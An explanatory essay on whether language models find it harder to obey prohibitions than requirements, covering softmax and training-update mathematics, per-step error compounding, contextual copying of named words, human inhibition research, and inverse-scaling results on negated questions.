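# Why inhibiting an action may be harder for language models than performing one

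## What holding back means for a language model

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. Chatbots work this way, as do agents, which are models that also operate software tools for a user. People steer both mostly with written instructions, which include requirements to do something ("begin every reply with STATUS:") and prohibitions against doing something ("never use bullet points").

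Language models sometimes break prohibitions while still following requirements. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) ran a scripted software-debugging conversation with both kinds of rule. At the thirteenth turn, Mistral Large 3 included the required incident number in every response but broke the ban on bullet points in 63% of them. Models also answer some negated questions as if the "not" were missing, and coding agents edit programs that need no edit. These failures suggest that holding back is harder for language models than acting. But models often use bullet points unprompted, so the ban may have failed because the habit was strong, and a ban on something the model rarely does might have held.

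### How a model chooses a token

The pieces of text are tokens: words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that keeps a long list of numbers (a vector) for each position in the text and revises it layer by layer. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer adds two things to it. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions, which is how an instruction at the top of a conversation can affect a word written much later. The feed-forward part then transforms what the position already holds. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at layer ℓ as

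h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The residual stream is a sum, so a token's logit is also a sum (setting aside a rescaling step), with a term for each attention and feed-forward output, as *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) sets out. Some terms raise the logit and others lower it. An instruction not to write "Paris" can work only by changing those terms.

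A function named softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)).

The software then either draws a token at random according to these probabilities or takes the most probable one. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so an instruction can make a word very unlikely but cannot rule it out. Because the probabilities sum to one, lowering one token's probability raises the total probability of the others. At this step, subtracting 4 from the logit of "Paris" has the same effect as adding 4 to the logit of every other token. If suppressing a word (lowering its probability) is harder than promoting it, the cause must come earlier, in how the network computes the logits or in how training shaped it.

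Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and it picks up most of its habits of wording there. Supervised fine-tuning trains it the same way on a far smaller set of example conversations with good replies. Preference training uses pairs of replies in which a person or another model has marked the better one, and it makes replies like the better one more likely and replies like the other less likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rates its attempts (by checking whether a program passes its tests, for example), and updates make high-scoring attempts more likely. In the first two stages, the training data specify what to write at each point, and everything else becomes less likely only as a by-product. Preference training and reinforcement learning can also directly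 lower the probability of a particular output that the model might have produced.

### There is always an output

A language model produces a token at every step, so it can't hold back by staying silent, as a person can. It has to produce an end marker even to stop, and that marker competes for probability with all the other tokens in its vocabulary. Holding back therefore always means producing something else, which may be another word, a refusal, the end marker or a report that nothing needed doing.

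In some agent software, the model has to write a specific string correctly for the user to receive nothing. OpenClaw, a program that runs its agent at intervals to check whether anything needs attention, instructs the agent to reply with a fixed acknowledgement when nothing does, and then deletes the acknowledgement. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a similar arrangement, in which the agent ends its turn with a silence marker and the software sends no message.

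A language model that refuses a request still has to produce text. *Thoughts on refusing harmful requests to large language models* says developers can train refusals on examples that pair an inappropriate request with an "elaborate apology". The text of a refusal can itself break the rule the model was asked to follow. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) included a rule against using a particular letter. GPT-5.2 broke this rule 493 times, but 443 of those were refusals in which it explained that the task was infeasible and used the letter in the explanation. Claude 4.7 Opus broke the rule 146 times, and in 46 of those it used the letter while restating the rule. A simple count of violations would attribute all of these to weak suppression, although only 50 of GPT-5.2's failures came from real attempts at the task.

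From here on, abstention means correctly giving no answer or taking no action. An agent has to finish the job to abstain, so failing to act isn't enough. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) gave coding agents reports of bugs that somebody had already fixed. It labeled an agent's result a "clean abstain" if the agent submitted an empty patch (a patch is a set of code changes), and it put agents that ran out of steps without submitting anything in a separate category.

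### Five cases

The phrase "holding back" covers tasks that put quite different demands on a model.

| Case | Example | A correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a negated question | "Which of these animals is not a mammal?" | The right animal |
| Avoiding a word | "Name the capital of France without using the word Paris" | A description, such as "the city on the Seine" |
| Dropping a habit | "Never use bullet points" | The same content in another form, throughout the reply |
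| Refusing a request | A request for help with a crime | A reply that declines |
| Leaving a tool unused | A report of a bug that is already fixed | An empty patch, or a report that no change is needed |

The negated question is somewhat different because it forbids nothing. The model has to work out what "not a mammal" refers to by constructing a representation of the alternative, and a wrong answer may come from misreading the question. With a forbidden word, the model may register the rule and still break it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026), the source of the Paris example, draws this distinction between comprehension and compliance. In its experiments, prohibitions often lowered the forbidden word's probability to some degree even when the model went on to write it, which is hard to explain if the model had missed the "not" altogether.

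A forbidden word usually has only one natural place in an answer, so a model that gets past that place has mostly succeeded, but a model told to drop a habit can slip back into it on any line. Refusal is different because developers deliberately train models to refuse, so declining a plainly harmful request may already be the default.

For a coding agent, holding back can mean leaving its editing tool unused. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) built 200 tasks in which the fix was already in place and the right submission changed no working code. Telling agents to reproduce the bug first did not reliably stop them from editing. Telling them that they could abstain if they found nothing to fix helped a good deal. It seems the agents could often check the code well enough but did not treat "no change" as a way of finishing. Gloaguen and colleagues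 suspect reinforcement learning is the cause, since the coding tasks that developers use for it nearly always call for a change. That explanation is plausible, but their experiments did not vary the training to test it.

### Three claims and a fair test

"Holding back is harder" can be a claim about behaviour, mechanism or training. The behavioural claim is that models break prohibitions more often than comparable requirements. The mechanistic claim is that the network computes a prohibition differently, for instance with components dedicated to lowering logits. The training claim is that making a behaviour rarer takes different updates, or more of them, than making one more common. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others. A network could handle both kinds of instruction with the same machinery and still break more prohibitions, because people tend to prohibit what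 models do a lot. It could also have separate machinery for prohibitions that works just as well. Gamage calls requirements "additive" and prohibitions "suppressive", which sounds like a finding about mechanism, but the evidence for the contrast consists of counts of broken rules.

Even the behavioural claim is difficult to test, because results depend heavily on the default probability, the chance that a model produces a behaviour when nothing forbids it. Rana measured this for single words, calling it "semantic pressure", by asking a question without a prohibition and recording the probability that the first word of the answer was the target, counting both capitalised and lower-case forms. Rana then added "do not use the word", with the same wording each time, and sampled answers from one mid-sized open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model broke the prohibition in 5% of samples where the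 default probability was below 0.2, and in 44% where it was 0.8 or more. A study that compared prohibitions against strong habits with easy requirements could therefore find a gap of that size without showing that prohibitions are harder in themselves.

A fair test compares a requirement and a prohibition that are equally far from the model's default. For a single word, the distance is the change needed in its logit relative to the alternatives. Lowering the word's probability from 90% to 10% divides its odds by 81, so its logit must fall by about 4.4 (the natural logarithm of 81), and raising the probability from 10% to 90% takes an equal increase. If models still break the prohibition more often than the requirement, the strength of the default cannot be the reason. A simpler test states one rule both ways, such as "never use bullet points" and "write only in full paragraphs." Both versions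 require much the same replies from the same starting point, so a difference in compliance would have to come largely from the wording.

The rules in Gamage's experiment do not pass this test. The model had to open each response with "STATUS:", close it with a fixed tag and include an incident number. It could not use the word "however", headings, code blocks, bullet points or the first person. Each required string is short and exact, and the model can copy it from the policy document and only has to write it once, whereas it has to avoid the forbidden habits in every line. Gamage graded the rules as easy, medium or hard, and put an easy and a hard rule on each side so that difficulty alone could not explain the result, but these grades do not measure how likely the model was to do each thing by default.

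The default matters just as much when interpreting a success. *Don't Say It!* (2026) had models play Taboo, a game in which players describe a word without using certain obvious clues. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, kept within the rules in 98.5% of descriptions when given the forbidden words in advance. Without the list, 34.0% of its descriptions would have passed anyway. Most of the compliance therefore came from the ban, which makes 98.5% a strong result for a prohibition. If 95% had passed without the list, the same result would have shown very little.

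### An early statement on a forum

The idea that models have particular trouble with "not" appeared early on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. In short posts there, Alex Ray argued against adversarial training, which searches for a model's bad outputs and trains against them. Ray's example was a project in which Redwood Research, a safety organisation, tried to produce a model that would not write fiction in which someone gets hurt. Ray objected that a model able to combine concepts can rebuild a banned one from permitted ones, because it still needs the concepts of knives and cutting food. A commenter replied that nobody was trying to remove the concept, and that injury was "just an arbitrary thing not to do", chosen because it was fairly easy to avoid.

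Ray took this to be the crux. Ray's intuition was that training present-day language models "to not do a thing they already do", or would probably do, is very difficult. Because a model's output is sampled, it can rule out a sequence only by giving it zero probability. Ray conjectured that training a model to confine the behaviour to contexts marked by a prefix in the text would work better, and thought someone could probably test this. Like the bullet points, the conjecture leaves unclear how much of the difficulty might come from withholding a behaviour and how much from the model's existing tendency towards it.

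### The human analogy

Psychologists have long studied how people hold back, mainly with two laboratory tasks. In a go/no-go task, the participant presses a button for one stimulus and refrains for another. In a stop-signal task, every trial starts with a cue to respond, and on a minority of trials a signal to cancel the response follows after a short delay. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) describes stopping as a race between a "go" process and a "stop" process. If the stop process finishes first, no response occurs. The race model lets researchers estimate how long stopping takes, even though a successful stop produces no response to time.

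In *Has stopping stopped making sense?*, Weber, Kemp and Hinder (2026) treat the go/no-go task as a measure of restraint, which means not starting an action, and the stop-signal task as a measure of cancelling one already under way. On some successful stop trials, muscle recordings show that contraction had begun before the stop took effect.

The analogy with language models is weakest here, because a model has no response already in motion to cancel. The prohibition is normally in the prompt before the reply begins, the model produces each token whole, and ordinary generation does not take back a token once it is out. The model's position is closer to the go/no-go task, since it chooses among outputs before any has begun. The nearest thing to a movement under way occurs within a single step, where a forbidden word's probability, read off layer by layer, can rise and then fall before the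 model picks a token. Rana saw this pattern in cases where the prohibition worked. Even within a step, there is no race against time, because the text passes through the same number of layers whether or not a rule applies.

The human research is more useful as a warning that an action's absence does not prove that an inhibitory process prevented it. David Badre makes this point in *Cognitive Control*, noting that people can avoid one behaviour by choosing another. In *Essays on the Concept of Inhibition*, by Anderson, Buzsáki and colleagues, Colin MacLeod similarly calls inhibition "a theory about the cause of that outcome". A language model can avoid one output only by choosing another, so the fact that it avoided a word is little evidence by itself of how it did so. In the same collection, Robert Bjork describes an old dispute about extinction, the fading of a conditioned response. Pavlov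 explained it by inhibition, while Guthrie held that the animal had merely learned a new response to the old signal. The training claim raises the same question about networks, whether training weakens an old behaviour or adds a new one that masks it.

The best-known human example is the white bear experiment, in which Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people to try not to think of a white bear and to ring a bell whenever they did. Niczyporuk (2025) reviews later experiments in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* and finds that people usually do have fewer unwanted thoughts while trying to suppress them, unless a second task occupies them. The rebound in those thoughts afterwards is no longer statistically significant once a meta-analysis corrects for small-study bias, so Niczyporuk considers the popular lesson that forbidding a thought brings it on overstated.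 *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tested suppression in transformers. Instructions to suppress a concept eliminated explicit mentions of it, and the resulting text was only slightly closer in meaning to the concept than text from prompts in which the concept was absent.

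## Theoretical reasons to expect a difference

There are four arguments that give reason to expect holding back to be harder than acting, none of which depends on an experiment with prohibitions. They concern the number of chances to fail, the information in an instruction, the effect of naming a forbidden word, and the arithmetic of training. Each describes a real effect, but only the argument about naming has much to do with prohibition itself.

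### More chances to fail

A prohibition usually applies at every step of a task, whereas many requirements need only one success. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps and has an independent 0.1% chance of doing the forbidden thing at each. The chance that it never does so is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so it breaks the rule in about 63% of runs. Now suppose the agent has to do something once, such as find a working fix, and each attempt succeeds half the time. The chance that ten attempts all fail is only about 0.1%. The agent therefore looks less reliable at obeying the prohibition, even though it errs on only 0.1% of steps and fails in half of its attempts at the fix.

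*Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) uses a standard distinction in computer science, dividing any specification of acceptable behaviour into a safety part, which requires that nothing bad ever happens, and a liveness part, which requires that something good eventually happens. A program breaks a safety rule at a definite step, but it can't break a liveness rule in any finite time, because the good thing could still happen later. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, similarly distinguishes maintenance obligations, which hold throughout, from achievement obligations, which must be fulfilled at some point. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) treats prohibitions as maintenance obligations. Ordinary software can satisfy every safety rule by doing nothing, but a language model doesn't have that option.

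But requirements can be permanent too. "Begin every reply with STATUS:" fails the first time a reply begins some other way, and a 0.1% lapse rate over 1,000 replies gives the same 63% chance of at least one failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that at 99% accuracy per step, the chance of getting every step right falls below half at 69 steps. This applies whether the steps are things to do or things to avoid. A deadline also turns a liveness rule into a safety rule, since the rule is broken if the deadline passes before the action is done. And some negative rules need only one success, such as "leave at least one paragraph free of jargon". The difference that matters is whether a rule must hold every time or be met only once, and most prohibitions must hold every time.

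Even two "always" rules can differ in how many chances a model has to break them. If a reply has 40 lines and the model lapses 1% of the time at each chance, it breaks a rule about the opening in 1% of replies and a rule about every line in 33%. Gamage's rules had this imbalance.

Tests of agents show that, even when nothing is forbidden, success rates depend heavily on whether an agent must succeed on every attempt or only once. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks, introduced pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed, whereas the older pass@k is the chance that at least one does. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), the model Kimi-K3 attempted 507 business tasks 20 times each. It succeeded at least once on 93.89% of them and every time on 17.60%.

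The 63% figure also assumes that lapses are independent, which is probably wrong for current agents. On *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of single runs. If every run had the same independent chance of passing, it would have passed all eight runs about 5% of the time (0.69^8), but it did so 44% of the time because its failures were concentrated on particular tasks. Lapses in restraint could cluster the same way. If one run in ten has a 1% lapse rate per step and the other nine have a rate of zero, the average is still 0.1%, but only 10% of 1,000-step runs contain a lapse.

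Accuracy can fall as a run goes on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, calls the assumption that errors compound independently across steps "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", which seems about right.

The ability to recover from errors may separate prohibitions from requirements more than the number of chances does. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of workflow segments individually, which predicts 35% success on chains of 20, but it completed 72.7% of those chains. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checks the end result and the earlier steps that later ones depend on, so some errors don't count. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* offers a simple model of recovery. At each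 step, a run without errors picks one up with probability q, and a run with an error recovers with probability r or fails permanently with probability b. With the paper's illustrative values of q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, and with r = 0.5, about 77% of runs survive 100 steps, compared with about 5% if every error were final. Showing the user a forbidden word is final in this sense, as is deleting a file that has no backup. A model that drafts privately and checks its draft can still correct an error before it becomes final, so even this disadvantage depends on the setup.

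By the same arithmetic, cutting the lapse rate per step from 0.1% to 0.01% reduces the share of 1,000-step runs with a lapse from 63% to under 10%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes the general point that once accuracy per step is high, a small gain greatly lengthens the task a model can complete.

### How much information a prohibition contains

Information theory measures how much a message narrows down the possibilities. Learning that a statement with probability q is true provides −log₂ q bits. If a model has 100,000 equally likely next tokens, naming the right one provides log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. Ruling one out provides −log₂ 0.99999, or about 0.000014 bits, less than a millionth as much. By this measure, a prohibition is a poor way to convey what somebody wants.

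The example is unrealistic because people usually forbid what they expect to happen, not one arbitrary option among thousands. If the model's default probability for a token is 0.9, ruling it out provides −log₂ 0.1, or 3.3 bits. Requiring that token would provide only 0.15 bits, since the model was likely to write it anyway. At a default probability of 0.5, the prohibition and the requirement each provide one bit. An instruction is therefore more informative the further it departs from the default, and a ban on a strong habit is quite informative.

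A prohibition doesn't specify a replacement, and how much this matters depends on the alternatives. If a coding agent can only edit a file or submit an empty patch, forbidding the edit leaves one option. A model forbidden to say "Paris" has to work out a description of the city by itself, but nearly any accurate one will do. Lack of information is a bigger problem for learning an exact answer from a list of wrong ones than for obeying a ban.

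A strong default also limits learning from rewards. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) shows that, on average, the information a reward can carry about the choice of a token cannot exceed the entropy at that position. Entropy is the average number of bits a choice provides, so it is low when one option dominates. If a default has probability 0.999 and there is a single alternative, a written ban on the default would provide about 10 bits, but the entropy is only 0.011 bits. The stronger a habit is, the more information an instruction against it can add, and the less a model can learn about it by trial and error, since it rarely produces anything else. The same problem affects training in a new behaviour, which has to appear before a reward can reinforce it.

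### Naming the forbidden word

The instruction "Do not mention Paris" puts "Paris" into the model's context, where attention can copy it. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) argues more broadly that a model has to activate a concept internally to suppress it.

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of copying in *Llama See, Llama Do*. They put short pieces of text in front of factual questions and recorded how the logits changed. Words from the added text became more likely as answers, even when the text was a single random word, such as "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes. These words usually started with probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, which could rise by a factor of 10 to 100. They traced this effect, which they call contextual entrainment, to between 3% and 10% of the model's attention heads (the units within each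 attention layer). Switching those heads off removed most of the effect.

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured the effect across model sizes in *Better and Worse with Scale*. In one older family of models, a random word's appearance in the context raised its logit by 0.82 in the smallest model (111 million parameters) and by 1.97 in the largest (13 billion). If nothing else changes, an increase of 1.97 multiplies a word's odds by about seven, which would raise its probability from 20% to 64%. If the same increase applied to a forbidden word whose probability was initially 90%, a ban would have to lower the word's logit by 6.4 instead of 4.4 to bring its probability down to 10%.

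It isn't clear that this trend would apply to prohibitions, because they are meaningful sentences and Kukreja and colleagues found the opposite trend for meaningful text. A false statement such as "The capital of Germany is Munich" raised the logit of "Munich" by 9.69 in the smallest model and by only 2.30 in the largest. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) tested whole sentences on 26 models and also found that copying weakens as models grow. None of these experiments used a prohibition, so they show a tendency to copy that a ban may have to overcome, but not how often that tendency leads a model to break the ban.

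Copying favours requirements over prohibitions even when everything else is equal, including the number of chances and the information. "Begin with STATUS:" and "Do not begin with STATUS:" both put the word into the context. Attention heads that copy it would make the first instruction easier to follow and the second harder.

The disadvantage is partly avoidable, though. The instruction "Write in full paragraphs" can replace a ban on bullet points without mentioning them. Rana, who regards naming the forbidden word as a risk factor, suggests describing it indirectly, as in "the word that rhymes with 'ferris'". Rana expects this to help where naming has raised the word's probability, but not where a strong default overrides the ban. Many prohibitions also don't contain the tokens they forbid. "Never use bullet points" contains no bullet symbol, so direct copying can't explain why a model keeps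 producing bullets after reading it. Mann and colleagues' broader version would still apply, but representing a concept is not the same as raising the probability of saying it. For example, a model may need to represent Paris in order to describe the city without naming it.

### What a training update does

Developers can also train a model to hold back, and here the mathematics appears to show that lowering a probability is less effective than raising one. The result follows from the softmax function. For token k, with logit z(k),

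log p(k) = z(k) − log Σ exp(z(j)).

Differentiating the last term with respect to z(j) gives exp(z(j)) divided by the sum, which is just p(j). The gradient of log p(k) is therefore

- 1 − p(k) for the logit of token k itself
- −p(j) for the logit of every other token j

An update that raises log p(k) adds these amounts, multiplied by a step size, to the logits, and an update that lowers log p(k) subtracts them.

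Suppose a model is answering the question about France's capital, and its next token is "Paris" with probability 0.90, "The" with 0.09 (as in "The city on the Seine"), or "It" with 0.01. The table shows the effect of one step of size 1. The last row uses a different loss function, explained below.

| Update | Change in the three logits | "Paris" | "The" | "It" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
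| Lower log p of "Paris" | −0.10, +0.09, +0.01 | 0.882 | 0.107 | 0.011 |
| Raise log p of "The" | −0.90, +0.91, −0.01 | 0.610 | 0.373 | 0.017 |
| Lower log p of "It" | +0.90, +0.09, −0.99 | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.002 |
| Unlikelihood loss on "Paris" | −0.90, +0.81, +0.09 | 0.632 | 0.349 | 0.019 |

Punishing "Paris" hardly affects it, because its own logit falls by only 1 − 0.90 = 0.10. Rewarding "The" reduces "Paris" far more. A step of 1 is much larger than a real training step, but the ratio between the two effects is still about nine to one for very small steps. It takes six penalties in a row to push "Paris" lower than a single reward for "The" does. The penalties are getting stronger by then, and they do not weaken later, because each further penalty lowers a token's logit by nearly a full unit as its probability approaches zero.

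Punishing "It" is worse, because "Paris" rises to 0.956 and "The", which was not punished, loses more than half its probability. Researchers call this the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) explains that the probability a penalty removes goes largely to whichever output was already most likely, and that the effect is stronger when the punished output was already rare. *SPS* (2026) extends the analysis from single tokens to whole sequences. A developer who trains against bad replies that the model would almost never write could therefore make its most likely replies even more likely.

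*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces the effect in an ordinary statistical classifier, so it is not specific to language. The paper argues that negative updates do harm only when the output they punish is already very unlikely. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves that when several outputs are likely, punishing one mostly shifts probability to the others, which is what a developer would want when the punished output is the bad habit.

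The weak effect on "Paris" comes from the choice to lower log p. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, proposed a different penalty for unwanted tokens. They wanted to stop models from repeating themselves: when their model always chose the likeliest token, 43% of the short word sequences in its text were repeats, against 0.5% in human writing. Their unlikelihood loss for a token k is

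L = −log(1 − p(k)).

Minimising the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p(k)), raises the combined probability of all tokens other than k. Its gradient is p(k) for the logit of k and −p(j) × p(k)/(1 − p(k)) for the logit of any other token j. Training subtracts the gradient, so the logit of k falls and the others rise. Suppose "Paris" has probability 0.90, "The" has 0.09 and a third token has 0.01. One step of size 1 against "Paris" changes their logits by −0.90, +0.81 and +0.09, and the probability of "Paris" falls to 0.632. Rewarding "The" instead would lower it only slightly further.

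The similarity arises because the unlikelihood step is exactly the weighted average of the steps that would reward "The" and "It", with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, their shares of the remaining probability. With only two possible tokens, penalizing one with this loss would be the same update as rewarding the other. The loss also has very little effect where lowering log p causes squeezing. Applying it to "It" leaves "Paris" at 0.901. So a penalty can be as strong as a reward, and the asymmetry comes from the loss function rather than from restraint itself.

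The unlikelihood loss might have its own drawback. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, warn that it can destabilise training because the factor p(k)/(1 − p(k)) reaches 99 when p(k) is 0.99, so they scale the loss down heavily. The factor grows without limit as p(k) approaches 1, but it multiplies the other tokens' probabilities, which add up to only 0.01 in this example. The changes to the other logits therefore sum to 0.99, and no logit ever moves by more than one step. The loss may still destabilise training once these changes pass through the network's shared weights, which this calculation leaves out.

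The table counts each update once, but in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts, and it produces "Paris" ten times as often as "The". Punishing "Paris" lowers its logit by 0.10 in 90% of attempts, an average of 0.09 per attempt. Rewarding "The" lowers the logit of "Paris" by 0.90 in 9% of attempts, an average of 0.081. The difference between the two methods therefore almost disappears. It disappears completely if the scoring procedure rewards "It" as well as "The", because punishing one behaviour and rewarding every alternative to it produce the same update on average.

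Squeezing mostly disappears too, because the model produces "It" in only 1% of attempts and so seldom receives the penalty, but squeezing still matters in less extreme cases. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) argues that rewards and penalties both tend to concentrate probability on the top candidate, because that candidate usually receives the rewards and also gains probability when other tokens are penalized. The paper is responding to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025), which argues that penalties shift probability to plausible alternatives. Both effects can occur in the example, depending on whether the penalty applies to "Paris" or "The".

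A strong default remains hard to change by this method. Zhu and colleagues count it as an advantage that penalties barely affect tokens to which the model gives a probability near 1, since this protects basic knowledge of language, but it protects bad habits equally well. At a default probability of 0.999, the average penalty is about ninety times weaker than at 0.9. Rewards don't solve this problem, because the model rarely produces anything else to reward. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, compares several attempts at the same prompt and scores each one relative to their average. If every attempt follows the habit, they all get the same score and provide no training signal. With eight attempts, that happens 43% of the time when the default probability is 0.9, and more than 99% of the time when it is 0.999.

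## Tests with negated questions and the effect of model size

The first tests of how language models handle "not" asked them to finish sentences. Kassner and Schütze reported in 2020 that pretrained models filled a gap in a sentence in much the same way with or without a "not". Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, ran similar tests on newer and larger models. The tests used 3,360 unfinished sentences such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of", each with a list of wrong completions ("painkiller", "drug", "medicine"), and measured what share of the probability on a model's top guesses went to words on the list. In GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, this share grew with size but stayed below 15%. In GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, it was 17%.

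These error rates are fairly low, and they are hard to interpret without knowing how often the models would have produced the same words if the sentence had no "not". Stronger evidence came from putting the affirmative sentence first, as in "An expectorant is a type of medicine. An expectorant isn't a type of", which made wrong completions much more common. This looks like the copying effect that Niu and colleagues later measured, and it suggests that the nearby word "medicine" influenced the models more than the "not" did.

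Training a model to follow instructions helped with some tasks but not others. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another when at least one of them is negated. On one set of examples, GPT-3 scored 27% and InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions, scored 64%. On the unfinished sentences, InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3. Truong and colleagues doubted that their main findings would hold for newer models, because ChatGPT did well on difficult examples in a small trial. They also cite Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022), who used carefully matched sentences and found that models did respond to negation. Gubelmann and Handschuh attributed the earlier failures to the way the tests presented negation.

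### Larger models, lower scores

Jang, Ye and Seo (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, found that larger models handled negation worse than smaller ones, a pattern known as inverse scaling. Researchers had expected the opposite, because larger models do better at most tasks. The study took nine standard tests and reversed the instructions, so that a request for "an appropriate ending" to a story became a request for "an inappropriate ending". In two model families, with sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, larger models did better on the original instructions and worse on the reversed ones. The average of the two scores stayed near 50% at every size.

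A model would get that average by ignoring the reversal. If it picks the right option for the original instruction in a share a of cases, and picks the same options under the reversed instruction, it scores 1 − a on the reversed version, and the two scores average 50% whatever the value of a. The falling curve is then the rising curve upside down. It shows that larger models knew more of the answers, and is not evidence that their grasp of negation got worse. The reversed instructions were not hard for people, since three 13-year-olds who tried samples from three of the tests beat the best method by an average of 31 points.

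Jang and colleagues also trained some smaller models on the reversed instructions. The models' scores on these rose, but their scores on the original instructions fell, and the average stayed near 50%. The models had apparently learned to give wrong answers without learning to distinguish the two kinds of instruction.

Most of these prompts don't contain the word "not". They call for an "incorrect" answer or an "unnatural" ending, so they are requirements rather than prohibitions, although a model would rarely produce such output by default.

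The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, collected more tasks on which larger models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe the 11 winners among 99 submissions. One winner, NeQA, consists of 300 two-option questions with a "not" added after "is":

- A beagle is not a type of: (A) dog, (B) pigeon

Human checkers agreed with the answer key on 98% of a sample of questions. Small models answered roughly at random. Beyond about 10^22 arithmetic operations of training, many model families, including GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and several from Anthropic, scored below chance, choosing the wrong answer more than half the time.

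Another winner, Pattern Match Suppression, is closer to a ban on a strong habit. The prompt asks for six symbols that alternate between A and B "but ending unexpectedly", and supplies the first five: A, B, A, B, A. The right continuation is another A. Human checkers agreed with the answer key every time, even though "unexpectedly" is a little vague. All the larger models scored zero except GPT-4 and a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on highly rated outputs. The smallest models did slightly better than the large ones, and McKenzie and colleagues suggest that this was because they were worse at spotting the pattern. If so, larger models did worse because they had a stronger tendency to continue the pattern, not because they found the instruction harder to understand.

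Two further winners show that inverse scaling isn't limited to prohibitions, since both tasks require the model to do something. In Memo Trap, the model must complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that the quotation ends in the word "heavy". Larger models tended to write "fonder" instead, and GPT-4 did worse than every version of GPT-3. In Resisting Correction, the model must repeat a sentence that contains a small mistake, and larger models more often corrected it.

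### How one curve combines two abilities

NeQA's authors, Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, explain its results by splitting the task in two. A model has to know the answer to the original question, and it has to treat the negated question differently. Let q be its accuracy on the original questions and n the probability that it switches its answer when it sees the "not". With two options, there are two ways to get a negated question right. The model can know the original answer and switch away from it, or it can be wrong about the original answer and fail to switch. Its accuracy on negated questions is therefore

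A = q × n + (1 − q) × (1 − n).

This rearranges to

A − ½ = 2 × (q − ½) × (n − ½).

In the second form, the last factor is negative if a model switches less than half the time, so every gain in knowledge pushes its score further below chance. Raising q from 50% to 90% lowers A from 50% to 10% when n = 0, but raises it from 50% to 90% when n = 1. When n = ½, q has no effect on A.

Zhang and colleagues found that q rises fairly steadily with model size, while the ability to tell negated questions from original ones stays near chance and then jumps. The shape of the curve depends on where the jump comes:

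- If it comes beyond the largest model in a family, scores only fall (inverse scaling).
- If it comes partway through, scores fall and then recover (U-shaped scaling).
- If it comes before the smallest model, scores only rise (positive scaling).

Changing the prompt changed how accuracy on negated questions varied across the four sizes of GPT-3. With a plain question, accuracy fell from 54% in the smallest model to 33% in the largest. With a short hint added, it fell from 55% to 35% and then recovered to 51%. With worked examples that included reasoning, it rose from 48% to 65%.

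The plain-question results are close to what a model would get by ignoring the "not". Models of the four sizes answered 44%, 47%, 61% and 76% of the original questions correctly, so ignoring the "not" would give 56%, 53%, 39% and 24% on the negated ones. They scored 54%, 54%, 36% and 33%.

The formula fits less well for two later, instruction-trained versions of GPT-3. They told negated questions from original ones 95% and 99% of the time and answered 94% and 95% of the original questions correctly. With n calculated from the first pair of figures by Zhang and colleagues' method, the formula predicts scores of about 85% and 93% on the negated questions, but the models scored 56% and 71%. Some error is unsurprising because the formula is meant to explain the shapes of the curves, not exact scores. Still, gaps this large suggest that a model can recognise a negated question and yet answer as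 if it were the original, so the two abilities may be partly separate.

Zhang and colleagues also chose their questions to make the trends more obvious. They drew the 100 questions for their main tests from a set where larger models clearly did better on the original versions. This is reasonable for explaining a trend, but it makes the trend look stronger than it would on an arbitrary set of questions.

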